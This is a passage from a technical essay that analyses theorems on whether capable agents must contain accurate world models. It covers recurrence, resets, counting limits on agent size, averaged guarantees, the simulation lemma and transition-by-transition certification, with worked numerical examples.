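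Reducing the goal to a single attempt doesn't solve the problem, because the agent's first action also becomes part of the history. If the agent opens with "Hello", it can never reach a history that opens with "Dear customer". At most one of the alternatives is then possible, so we can learn almost nothing about p from the agent's choice.

The proof requires the environment to be both finite and communicating. Capping the length of histories makes the set of histories finite, but no history ever recurs, so the environment is still not communicating. The growing backlog is communicating, but it has infinitely many states.

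Goals that don't require returning to a state can still distinguish good agents from bad ones. For example, an agent could meet a goal either by offering a discount that the customer accepts or by sending a reminder after which she pays. As with immediate goals, the agent's choice shows which option is more likely to succeed, but not the probability of either. Comparing many sets of possible replies could narrow down the probabilities, but the agent would have to be competent at goals about arbitrary lists of texts.

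Bowling and Elelimy propose a different performance condition, called hindsight rationality. It is based on how much more reward, on average, a systematic change to the agent's policy would have earned from the histories the agent actually reached. For any such change, this advantage must shrink to zero as the agent gains experience. The condition makes sense even if nothing recurs, but Bowling and Elelimy don't derive a world model from it. They also acknowledge that it doesn't give a complete ranking of agents, because different agents reach different histories.

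### Using the context window as the state

When a language model has a limited context window, the text in that window can recur. Zekri and colleagues prove that such a model, as it generates text, eventually settles into a single long-run distribution over full windows. The model can get from any full window to any other, because K new tokens replace all the old ones and the model gives every token some probability. It is therefore certain to return to any full window, as in Lemma 1.

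The process can take a very long time to settle, though. In the example with two tokens and a window of three, it settled within about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it hadn't settled after a million steps. A process that visits $10^{1004}$ contexts equally often returns to a given context once every $10^{1004}$ steps on average.

An agent that can write any text could return to an earlier state much faster by copying the old conversation, including the customer's messages, back into its context window. But the customer would still remember what had happened since. Zekri and colleagues avoid this problem because their process describes a model writing alone, with no separate actions.

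Suppose a customer accepts each offer with probability 0.3 until she has accepted one, and then never accepts another. The agent restores the same text before each attempt. In ten attempts, the number of acceptances is 0 with probability 0.028 and 1 otherwise, so an optimal agent switches at k = 1 and the estimate is 0.1. With 100 attempts, the estimate is 0.01. Deeper goals make the estimate worse because p depends on whether she has already accepted an offer, which is outside the window.

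The guarantee also doesn't cover short conversations, because a state can recur only once the window is full. If the window holds a million tokens, the agent may finish most of its conversations before reaching any state it could return to.

### Resets and fresh conversations

Another option is to restart the environment. Bowling and Elelimy point out that most reinforcement learning benchmarks consist of separate episodes, which makes them communicating. Researchers often cut even naturally continuing environments such as Minecraft into episodes for training.

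The same approach works for full histories if every conversation has a maximum length and then restarts from the same point. The agent can return to any history possible from that starting point by repeating the conversation until that history recurs. If a customer has ten equally likely replies at each turn, repeating the same five replies takes 100,000 conversations on average, so 50 attempts from that history take about five million.

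The outsider can question the agent without anyone holding these conversations, because the outsider observes only the agent's first action. But the reset must restore everything that affects the next reply. Behdin and colleagues describe a recommendation system that changes users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content. They also describe how each match made by the ride-hailing company Lyft moves a driver, which changes the matches that are possible later. Opening a new conversation does not reverse either change.

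The estimate can be unreliable even if the customer never changes. Suppose half of all customers accept 80% of offers and the other half accept 20%, and the agent can't tell which kind it has. If every fresh conversation is with the same customer, the number of acceptances in 100 attempts is likely to be near 80 or near 20. For values of k between these, both alternatives have about a 50% chance, so even a small failure rate lets the agent choose either. With δ = 0.1, the estimate can be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. Deeper goals widen this range towards 0.2 to 0.8.

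If each conversation is instead with a new, randomly chosen customer, the attempts are independent and the estimate approaches the average acceptance rate of 0.5. Resets can therefore support a guarantee about a population of customers, as long as that population stays the same.

### Using the outside system as the state

If the state is defined as the files, programs and people themselves, the agent doesn't have to repeat an exact text, but it still has to be able to return to earlier states. This is realistic for some software, where the agent can run a program again or restore a file from a backup. But the agent can't return a customer to the state they were in before they read a message.

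Many real tasks also end when they succeed, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a refund request succeeds half the time. A rejected request can always be resubmitted, but a successful one closes the case, and an identical case has only a 10% chance of ever arising again. With these numbers, the estimate approaches 0.09 rather than 0.5, as the last row of the table above shows. If failures cause permanent damage instead, as when a faulty command deletes the files it needs, the estimate is too high.

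A state is easier to revisit when the system is described in less detail, because fewer things have to match. The agent might only need to restore a few variables, or to reach a history that is equivalent for prediction, as in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), which maps histories to summary states. If the description left out which messages the agent had already sent, the refund case could recur, but p would stay the same only if those messages had no effect on the next decision.

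## Whether an agent of limited size can meet the premise

Even if an agent can return to every state, it may be too small to meet the performance condition. Richens and colleagues put no limit on the memory an agent's policy uses. A real agent has limited memory, and if its policy determines a table of transition probabilities, that memory must be able to hold the information in the table.

### Counting policies and environments

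A counting argument makes this precise. It is not in the paper by Richens and colleagues, but it follows from their theorem.

Suppose agents of the same design differ only in W bits of memory, which might store the weights of a neural network. These bits have 2^W possible settings, so the design allows at most 2^W different policies.

The recovery procedure takes only the policy as input, so it returns the same table for the same policy in any environment with the same states and actions. If one policy meets the performance condition in two environments, the table must be within the error limit for each. No transition probability can therefore differ between them by more than the sum of their error limits.

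Two environments are *clearly distinct* if at least one transition probability differs between them by more than this sum. In any collection of pairwise clearly distinct environments, each policy can meet the condition in at most one. All agents of W bits together can therefore meet it in at most 2^W of them.

The count is simplest when every action has only one possible result, so that all transition probabilities are 0 or 1. The procedure recovers these probabilities exactly at any failure rate below 1, even from goals with a single attempt. Any two different environments of this kind are therefore clearly distinct.

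The environment must also be communicating. To ensure this, we can arrange the states in a circle and let one action always move the agent one place along. Every other action can lead anywhere. This leaves (|A|−1)|S| free rows in the table, each with |S| possible results, so specifying the environment takes

$$(|A|-1)\,|S|\,\log_2|S|\ \text{bits}.$$

For a factory with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 346 bits, or 44 bytes.

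### A world of three-token strings

If each state is a string of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 states. With ten actions, specifying the environment takes about 4.5 × 10^17 bits. A neural network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is 28,000 times too few.

| Length of string | Number of states | Bits to specify the environment | Do a trillion 16-bit parameters have room? |
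|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10^5 | 1.5 × 10^7 | Yes |
| 2 tokens | 10^10 | 3.0 × 10^12 | Yes |
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^17 | No |
| 1,000 tokens | 10^5000 | 1.5 × 10^5005 | No |

For three-token strings, there are about 10^(1.35 × 10^17) possible environments. Networks of this size can meet the premise in at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) of them. In almost all of these environments, therefore, no network of this size can meet the premise, regardless of training.

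A similar count shows that in almost all of these environments, the network can get at most about one in 19,000 free rows right. For each of the other rows, there is a goal at which it fails completely.

Allowing for chance makes little difference to the argument. At a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, each error limit is at most 0.075, which is small enough to distinguish probabilities that differ by more than 0.15. Specifying a probability this coarsely takes only a few bits, compared with about 50 bits for specifying the next state.

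### Worlds with short descriptions

An environment can have an enormous table and still be easy to describe. If action number j always moves the agent j places around the circle, that one rule determines all 10^16 rows. A small agent could store the rule and compute any row as needed.

An agent can meet the premise in one of these deterministic environments only if such a description exists. A program that combines the agent and the recovery procedure would print the whole table. The shortest description of the table is therefore no longer than W bits plus a fixed amount for the procedure and the agent's basic design.

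The reverse is true only if we ignore computing time. A short description contains enough information to find the best action for every goal, so an agent that combined it with a planning program would be small enough. But planning might take too long to be practical.

"Almost all" here means almost all possible tables, and most of those are arbitrary lists. Real environments are not drawn at random from them. The rules of a file system, for example, are short compared with the number of states it can be in. Grouping equivalent states or using separate variables can also shorten the description of an environment.

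People are harder to describe, because a customer's reply can depend on facts that don't follow from any general rule. Those facts may still fit in a network. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm has a million customers and each one's history and preferences take 10,000 bits. The total is 10^10 bits, well within the capacity of a trillion-parameter network, even though the customers could have more conversations than anyone could list. The network would also need general rules for how such facts affect a reply, and nobody knows how many bits those rules would take.

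### Learning on the job

A small agent can't meet the premise by learning as it works. The theorem allows the agent to learn, since its policy can depend on the whole history, but the recovery procedure uses only the agent's first action for each goal, which it takes before it has any new experience. The agent must already be able to choose well at that point. Anything it learned earlier, in training or on previous tasks, has to be in its W bits.

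The same applies to notes and databases. If the agent can consult a file before its first action, its contents count towards W, but if opening the file is itself an action in the environment, the information arrives too late.

We could change the goals so that the agent may experiment before committing to an alternative. A robot that didn't know how often repairs work could then try a hundred repairs, count the successes and choose accordingly. Besides what it needs to find its way to the machine, it would have to remember only two numbers. But its choice would show that it can measure a transition probability, not that its policy already contained one.

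Experiments also take time. The world of three-token strings has 9 × 10^15 free rows, and each step reveals at most one. At a thousand steps per second, trying every row once would take at least 285,000 years. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that where learning a model in advance isn't feasible, there can be no guarantee that an agent will generalise to long tasks. The agent will then need to do some learning during the task, and the speed of interaction limits that learning.

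### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) is the broader claim that, for many problems, the world is multiple orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which cannot represent the optimal policy even with unlimited data. This summary is from the Canadian AI institute Amii's notice of an earlier talk by Javed (Amii, 2023). Javed also argued that learning algorithms can fail under these conditions even if they work well for agents with more parameters than they need.

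If the hypothesis is right, an agent has to choose what to know. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) says that a small agent in a big world must take in, keep and discard the right information. For example, a mail agent might learn about this month's faulty product and forget about last year's. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed argue in a Sequoia Capital interview that an agent must continuously update its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

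One argument for the hypothesis doesn't depend on the size of today's computers. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that an agent is part of its environment. To model the environment in every detail, the agent would have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model would need to be as big as the whole agent.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea in *The World Is Bigger!*. They criticise earlier versions of the hypothesis that cap the agent's memory, computing power or energy use, because such caps can be arbitrary and limit how much an agent can benefit from becoming larger. But without a cap, a large enough agent could outgrow any environment of fixed size. They therefore place the agent inside an environment that can carry out any computation. The agent occupies only a finite part of this environment,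 so it is always smaller and cannot produce some patterns of behaviour.

Their example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent could easily store this rule, even though the grid has infinitely many possible states, but it couldn't store the current colour of every cell. The embedding argument therefore limits what an agent can know about the current state, while the counting argument limits what it can know about the rules. Only the counting argument applies to Richens and colleagues' theorem, because they assume that the agent observes the full state.

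Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent in their setting does worse if it stops learning. They measure performance by an objective they call interactivity, which rewards behaviour that the agent can predict better by learning from its experience. In the version they use for the proof, interactivity is zero if the agent's predictions stop changing. The result doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as handling refunds correctly, has to keep learning.

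Lu and colleagues apply the big world hypothesis to necessity theorems. They argue that there are far more long-term goals than any agent could explore with a realistic amount of interaction, so its abilities will be uneven. This limit is on the agent's experience rather than its memory. Their proof that no imperfect agent can keep a fixed failure rate at every depth doesn't involve the agent's size either. The counting argument is closer to the hypothesis as Javed presented it, but it shows why the number of states alone is the wrong measure of how big a world is.

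### How much an optimal policy reveals

The theorems discussed so far require the agent to perform well on a huge number of goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much information a policy contains about the environment if the agent has only one goal.

In their setting, each state gives the agent a fixed reward, and at least two states give different rewards. The agent maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its long-run average, or a total that gives later rewards less weight. Its policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. An observer starts by treating every possible table of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues prove that this gives the observer exactly

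$$|S|\log_2|A|\ \text{bits}$$

of information about the environment. For the factory, this is about 46 bits.

The formula comes from counting policies. A policy picks one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| policies. Harwood and colleagues take an environment and any two policies, and swap the transition probabilities of the two policies' actions in every state where they differ. The second policy then behaves exactly as the first did before the swap, so it is optimal in the new environment if the first was optimal in the old one. The swap also preserves volume in the space of possible transition tables, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of that space.

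Ties between policies could spoil this division, but the proof shows that they occur in almost no environments. The difference in value between two policies is a smooth enough function of the transition probabilities that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Any two policies perform differently in some environment, so the first case is impossible. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to a fraction 1/|A|^|S| of the space.

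The proof requires a finite number of states because it divides a space of finite volume into equal parts. It doesn't need to assume that the environment is communicating, because if all tables are equally likely, every transition has a probability above zero in almost every environment. The agent can then get from any state to any other in one step, which is not true of text.

Together, this result and the counting argument show that an agent can be too small even for a single goal. Agents of W bits have at most 2^W policies, so they can be optimal in at most a fraction 2^W/|A|^|S| of the environments. With 10^15 states and ten actions, specifying the optimal policy takes about 3.3 × 10^15 bits, 200 times the capacity of the trillion-parameter network, so networks of that size can be exactly optimal in only a tiny share of these environments.

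However, an agent could do almost as well with far less information. In a typical environment of this kind, every action spreads the agent's chances over all 10^15 states in nearly the same way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a short calculation shows that the long-run average rewards of any two policies almost always differ by less than one millionth. An agent that always took the same action would therefore be nearly optimal, and its policy would reveal almost nothing about the environment. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must contain in general and don't cover policies that use memory or act at random.

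## Guarantees averaged over goals or over visited states

Richens and colleagues' theorem gives no information about an agent's model if the agent fails completely at even one goal, however well it does at the others. Real agents nearly always fail at something, so a useful guarantee has to hold despite some failures. One way to get such a guarantee is to replace the worst case with an average.

Under a guarantee averaged over goals, an agent that does well on average over some distribution of goals has a model that is accurate on average. A guarantee can instead weight the error in each state by how often a given policy visits that state. Both kinds are weaker than the worst-case guarantee, which limits the error in every transition probability.

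### An experiment outside the theorem's reach

In their experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues limited each action to five possible next states, because in a more densely connected environment almost any policy would eventually reach any target. They trained ten agents on records of random actions at each of eleven lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and used Algorithm 2 to query the agents at goal depths from 10 to 600.

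Although the agents' complete failures at some goals made the theorem's bound trivial, the recovered tables were often accurate, as their mean errors show.

| Goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Expected error of the agent's own estimates | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

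The last row, a calculation that is not in the paper, explains why the error stops falling. The agents estimated each transition probability from how often they had seen the transition. With 100 combinations of state and action, a record of 10,000 steps contains about 100 trials of each. A frequency based on v trials differs from the true p by about √(2p(1−p)/(πv)) on average, which is 0.032 for p = 0.2 and v = 100. Deeper goals let the outsider read an agent's estimates more precisely, but they don't make those estimates more accurate.

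The calculation assumes that random actions try every combination about equally often, and that the mean error covers only possible next states. If so, a guess of zero for every entry would have a mean error of at least 0.2, because there are at most five possible next states and their probabilities add up to 1. The least trained agents were hardly better than this guess at a depth of 10.

Richens and colleagues report that the mean error falls as 1/√n, like the theorem's bound. But n here is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stays below 4%, so the result compares agents with different amounts of training. For any one agent, questions deeper than 200 hardly reduced the error.

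An agent can fail almost completely at one goal and still do well on average. Suppose repairs succeed 30% of the time, but the factory robot estimates 25%. In Algorithm 2, the robot chooses between a run of k successes and a run of 100 failures, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It switches to the failures at k = 21, although 21 successes in a row are actually about 32,000 times as likely, so its shortfall on this goal is above 99.99%. But the procedure stops at the first switch, and all the robot's earlier choices were right, so its average shortfall over the 21 goals is about 5%.

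If the robot estimated 35% instead, it would switch too late and give twelve wrong answers before the procedure stopped. Its average shortfall would be about 26%, even though its estimate would be just as far from the truth. An average therefore depends heavily on which goals it includes.

The agents also planned with an explicit model, choosing whichever alternative their estimated probabilities favoured. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that Richens and colleagues built into the agents, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

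### Average performance on bets

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a theorem for agents that do well only on average. It treats each either-or goal from the original proof as a bet. The robot bets that repairs will succeed either at most k times in m attempts or more than k times. It may choose at random, so let w be the probability that it makes the worse bet.

If the better bet wins with probability ½ + g, the worse one wins with probability ½ − g. The robot's relative shortfall, which Nayebi calls normalised regret, is then at least

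$$w\cdot\frac{4g}{1+2g}.$$

In the earlier example with ten attempts and p = 0.3, the better bet at k = 4 wins 85% of the time. A robot that always made the worse bet would have a shortfall of 82%, so a shortfall of 8.2% means that w is at most 0.1. At k = 2, where the better bet wins only 61.7% of the time, the same shortfall allows a w as high as 0.22. A low shortfall therefore rules out frequent mistakes on clear-cut bets but only weakly limits mistakes on close ones.

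To estimate p, the outsider adds up the robot's probabilities of betting on "more than k" for every k from 0 to m, subtracts ½ and divides by m. The theorem assumes that the robot's average shortfall is at most $\bar\delta$, where the average gives equal weight to every state, action, next state and k. For any cutoff γ between 0 and ½, the average error then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat p-p|\;\le\;2t_\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)}+O\!\left(\frac1m\right),$$

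$$t_\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}},\qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

The cutoff γ separates close bets, those with g below γ, from clear ones. The robot may get every close bet wrong with little loss in performance. Close bets occur only within t_γ standard deviations of the expected number of successes, which gives the first term. The second term covers mistakes on the clear bets, and the third covers rounding. Tracing the constants through the proof shows that the last two terms together are at most $(1+1/m)\,\bar\delta/c(\gamma)+3.5/m$.

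For 1,000 attempts and an average shortfall of 1%, the best cutoff is about 0.15 and the bound is about 0.07 if we make no assumption about p. More attempts lower the bound, but never below $\bar\delta$. In the worst-case theorem, any fixed failure rate below 1 allows an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough. This doesn't hold for the averaged version because the robot's mistakes may all concern the same few transitions. If the robot always makes the worse bet on 1% of transitions and is perfect on the rest, its average shortfall is at most 1% at every depth, but its estimates for that 1% can be completely wrong.

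### What the average assumes about the goals

Nayebi emphasises that his bound doesn't depend on the number of goals. This matters for testing because a random sample of about 18,500 goals is enough to estimate an average shortfall to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whether there are a million goals or $10^{2000}$. Such a sample can't show that the agent does well at every goal. To measure the shortfall on each sampled goal, the evaluator also has to know how well the best policy would do.

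Each row of the table adds up to 1, so the average entry is 1/|S|, and a table of zeros has an average error of exactly 1/|S|. For the factory this is 0.05, which is lower than the bound of 0.07 above. The rounding term of 3.5/m alone is larger than 1/|S| unless the number of attempts, m, exceeds 3.5|S|, which is 70 in the factory and 3.5 × 10^15 in the world of three-token strings.

The premise also becomes very weak. Suppose the robot always bets on "at most k", whatever the goal. It makes the worse bet only when k is below the typical number of successes, which happens for roughly a fraction p of the possible values of k. Since p averages 1/|S|, the robot's average shortfall is also roughly 1/|S|. In a world with 10^15 states, this robot would score almost perfectly without knowing anything about the world.

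These calculations aren't in Nayebi's paper, but he warns of the same problem for agents with partial observation. If one answer is almost always right, an agent that always gives it can do very well without predicting anything. His results for agents with partial observation are therefore informative only if the evaluation includes enough clear bets on both sides. For the table of transition probabilities, an evaluator could achieve this by mostly testing likely transitions, but would have to know in advance which transitions are likely.

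### Bets that don't require a return

For agents that observe only part of their environment, Nayebi replaces the repeated attempts with a *test*, which consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow them. For example, the mail agent sends an offer, and the event is that the customer accepts. The agent first reports its bet through a channel that doesn't affect the environment, and then the actions are carried out once. The environment doesn't have to return to an earlier state, so this version can apply to conversations that only grow.

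Simple bets on whether the event will happen reveal only whether its probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that even an optimal agent may make the same bets in two environments where the probabilities differ. To recover the probability, he gives the agent a choice between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, these chances are 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. If the customer accepts 30% of offers, an optimal agent prefers betting on the customer accepting to the three worst lotteries, which gives an estimate of 3/10.

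With K lotteries and an average shortfall of $\bar\delta$, the average squared error of these estimates is at most

$$2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

For ten lotteries, an average shortfall of 0.1% corresponds to a typical error of 0.067, and a shortfall of 1% corresponds to 0.15. The formula includes neither the number of states nor the number of tests. Nayebi suggests applying the method to advanced agents in open-ended settings.

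However, this bound applies to an average over whichever histories and tests the evaluator chooses. Nayebi points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. With 1,000 equally weighted tests, the bound for ten lotteries and a 0.1% shortfall allows any one estimate to be completely wrong. His result on modularity, which concerns tests that fall into separate blocks, depends on the choice of tests in the same way.

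The shortfall is also hard to measure when histories don't recur. An evaluator sees the customer's response to a particular conversation only once. Testing the agent with many customers shows how often it wins its bets, but not how often the best possible policy would. If the agent loses a bet, it may have been wrong about the customer, or the customer may have done something unlikely.

The bound depends on size again when the rules to be recovered predict further ahead. Nayebi assumes here that d core predictions determine all the others by linear rules, and that the evaluator can test the agent on d suitable histories. The total squared error in the measurements is then at most d²(1 + |A||O|) times the bound above, where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. With ten core predictions, one action and 100,000 possible tokens, that factor is about ten million. Nayebi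 expects the linear assumptions to hold in restricted workflows that can be reset.

### How model errors add up over time

A bound on a model's error is useful only if it also limits the error in the model's predictions. The *simulation lemma*, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002), connects the two by comparing what a policy achieves in the real environment with what it would achieve in the model.

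The uniform version assumes a row error of at most ε for every state and action. It measures performance by a discounted total, in which a reward t steps away counts β^t times as much as an immediate one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, the original lemma limits the error in this total to

$$\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{2(1-\beta)^2}.$$

For β = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. A row error of 0.01 gives a bound of 49.5, but a row error of 0.1 gives 495, which is trivial because it exceeds the highest possible total. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the usual proof, which adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total misplaced probability has reached 1.

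They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still have in common. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of this overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε/2)^t remains after t steps. The corrected limit is

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}-\frac{1}{1-\beta(1-\varepsilon/2)},$$

which is about 33 for a row error of 0.01 and 83 for a row error of 0.1. No better limit is possible in general. Suppose a machine never breaks, but the model gives it a 5% chance of breaking for good at each step. The row error is 0.1, and the model's prediction of the machine's total working time is wrong by exactly 83.

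A row error of 0.1 is therefore adequate only for short predictions, because the guaranteed overlap falls to about 60% after ten steps and below 8% after fifty. The model-learning paper *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further progress must come from training models differently, not from better analysis of this gap.

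The uniform version also requires an error limit for every state and action, which nobody could check for text. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this requirement as hard to achieve or assess in practice.

### Weighting errors by visits

The visit-weighted version removes this requirement. Let E be any event that depends on the next H steps, such as the customer accepting an offer within 100 messages. The true and predicted probabilities of E under a policy π then satisfy

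$$|P(E)-\hat P(E)|\;\le\;H\times\big(\text{average of half the row error over the states and actions that }\pi\text{ visits}\big).$$

This follows from replacing the real environment with the model one step at a time, starting with the last. Each replacement changes the probability of E by at most half the row error in the state the policy has reached by then, so states the policy never reaches contribute nothing. The size of the state space doesn't appear in the bound. *MoMA* (2024) proves a version for discounted totals that allows infinite sets of states and actions.

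The average can also be taken over the states that the policy would visit inside the model, as in *Reward-Free Curricula*. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the agent will never receive a legal threat. Its errors about what happens after a threat then have no weight, because the policy never reaches those states inside the model, but its failure to predict that a message will provoke the threat still counts.

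Suppose a mail agent's model is exactly right except when a customer threatens to sue, when it is completely wrong. Under the agent's current policy, such threats make up 0.01% of the messages it receives. Half the row error is at most 1 for any message, so its expected total over 100 messages is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

Now the firm considers refusing all refunds. If this policy makes legal threats 1,000 times as common, they make up 10% of messages. The limit is then 0.1 per message and becomes trivial after ten messages. The firm can't use the same model to find out what the new policy would lead to.

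### How far a guarantee carries over to another policy

The *concentrability coefficient* measures how much a change of policy can magnify an average error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the largest ratio

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where μ is how often the existing data contain action a in state s at a given step, and $d^\pi$ is how often the new policy π takes that action in that state at the same step. The average error under the new policy is at most C times the average error in the data. In the mail example, C is at least 1,000, which turns an average error of 0.0001 into 0.1.

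C can be small even in a large environment if the two policies behave alike, but it can also be very large. The frequencies μ add up to 1 over |S||A| state-action pairs, so at least one pair has a frequency of 1/(|S||A|) or less. If some policy is certain to visit that pair at that step, C is at least |S||A| for that policy. This lower bound is 100 in the factory, and 10^1005 for the 10^1004 sensible contexts estimated earlier if each allows ten actions.

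If the state is the full history, C can grow exponentially with the length of a conversation. Suppose the data come from an agent that always chose between two replies with equal probability, while the new policy always picks the first. The customer's probabilities are the same under both policies, so only the agent's choices affect the ratio. For histories the new policy can produce, the ratio doubles with each message the agent sends. After 50 such messages, C is 2^50, or about 10^15, even though the agent in the data picked the first reply about half the time.

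*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that learning from existing data requires this kind of coverage. If C is finite for the best policy, a nearly optimal policy can be found with enough data, though the number of samples in this result still grows in proportion to |S|. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement over the policy that collected the data.

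*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) discusses less demanding measures of coverage, which depend on which models are still plausible given the data, not only on visits. If the same rule governs common and rare states, data on the common ones can rule out models that are wrong about the rare ones. These measures can be much smaller than C, but they depend on assumptions about which models are possible.

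If an evaluator draws the histories from the agent's normal work, Nayebi's theorem gives a visit-weighted guarantee for the chosen tests. This is not enough to apply the simulation lemma, which needs a bound on the error in entire transition rows. A row's error can be large even if the average error over a few chosen events is small. The guarantee therefore covers predictions about the tested events, but not necessarily longer plans that depend on everything else the customer might write.

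### Rare situations and safety checks

Safety uses for an accurate model, according to Richens and colleagues, include checking an agent's plans, exploring safely and predicting how people will respond. They argue that their theorem is promising for these uses because the recovered model becomes more accurate as agents become more capable. That argument relies on the worst-case guarantee, because a guarantee averaged over goals or visited states can hold even if the model is wrong in the situations a safety check is meant to examine.

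Suppose an evaluation contains 10,000 equally weighted tests, ten of which concern irreversible harm, such as deleting a customer's records. An agent can fail all ten completely and still have an average shortfall of only 0.1%. An average over visited states can hide the same failures, because firms try to prevent agents from ever reaching those states. An untried plan may also lead to states missing from the agent's records, so C may be huge or infinite for the plan that most needs checking.

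An evaluator can give important cases more weight. If the ten tests make up half of the total weight, an average shortfall of 0.1% limits the average shortfall on those ten to 0.2%. Someone must identify the dangerous situations beforehand and know the right answers. This could work for deleted records, which are easy to anticipate and simulate, but not for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Certificates for single transitions are another way to keep an average from hiding errors in a specific prediction.

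## Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues certify chosen transitions rather than the whole table. Their examples come from web tasks, where success often depends on a single step, such as logging in, selecting the right version of an item or submitting a checkout form. An agent can be wrong about the rest of the website and still complete the purchase.

### Comparing exact counts

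A goal is *transition-specific* if the best possible chance of achieving it depends on only one transition probability p. In the factory, a goal that requires ten attempts at a repair qualifies, because the robot is certain to get back to the broken machine each time. A goal of repairing the machine and then moving left at the first try does not, because the chance of achieving it also depends on how often moves succeed. To certify the repair, the robot needs a low failure rate only on goals specific to the repair, however often it fails at other goals.

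The questions differ slightly from those of Richens and colleagues. Suppose again that repairs succeed with probability p = 0.3. The robot has to do one of the following:

- Choose "repair" now, and then succeed exactly r times in ten attempts.
- Choose "wait" now, and then succeed exactly r + 1 times in ten attempts.

| r | Chance of exactly r | Chance of exactly r + 1 | First action of an optimal robot |
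|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.121 | wait |
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.233 | wait |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.267 | wait |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.200 | repair |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.103 | repair |

The successes can come in any order. If the goal fixed the order, the two alternatives would differ in only one attempt, and every question would reveal only whether p is above or below one half.

With m attempts, r + 1 successes are more likely than r when p is above (r+1)/(m+1), so the switch at r = 3 places p between 3/11 and 4/11. The estimate is the midpoint, 3.5/11, or about 0.32. (Lu and colleagues write n for the number of attempts, but the goal depth is still 2m + 1.)

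As before, a robot with failure rate δ can choose an alternative only if its chance is at least 1 − δ times the other's. Choosing "repair" therefore implies an upper limit on p, and choosing "wait" a lower limit:

$$p\le\frac{r+1}{m+1-\delta(m-r)},\qquad p\ge\frac{(r+1)(1-\delta)}{m+1-\delta(r+1)}.$$

Applying these limits on either side of the switch gives the main result, which holds for δ below one half:

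$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta\,p(1-p)}{1-2\delta}.$$

The first term comes from the spacing of the possible estimates, and the second from the agent's mistakes. For ten attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.083, and the actual error in the example is 0.018.

### The filter

An evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the robot's failure rate is low enough for this bound to apply, so they use a procedure called the *filter* to decide. They ask the robot all m questions, turn each answer into a limit on p, and issue a certificate if the true p satisfies every limit and the robot switched at least once.

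With δ = 0.1, the answers in the table place p between 0.25 and 0.39, so the robot gets its certificate for repairs. A robot that acts as if repairs succeed half the time would still choose "wait" at r = 4, which implies that p is at least 0.43. Since p is actually 0.3, that robot gets no certificate. For transitions that never or always happen, a separate version of the filter uses the older "at most k" questions.

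The filter therefore requires the true transition probability $p$, or a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues suggest taking it from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements, and stress that the later step of computing $\hat p$ from the agent's choices doesn't use it. But an evaluator who knows $p$ could compare it with $\hat p$ directly. The filter nearly does this already, since it certifies a transition when $p$ falls inside a narrow range around $\hat p$, so certified estimates are accurate largely because the filter rejects those whose range excludes $p$.

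A certificate can still help predict how an agent will weigh a step when it chooses between plans, but the evaluator can't learn anything new about the environment from it, as they could from the original recovery procedure. If the evaluator's estimate of p may be off by 0.01, the guarantee also loosens by about 0.01. Estimating a probability near one half to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 trials.

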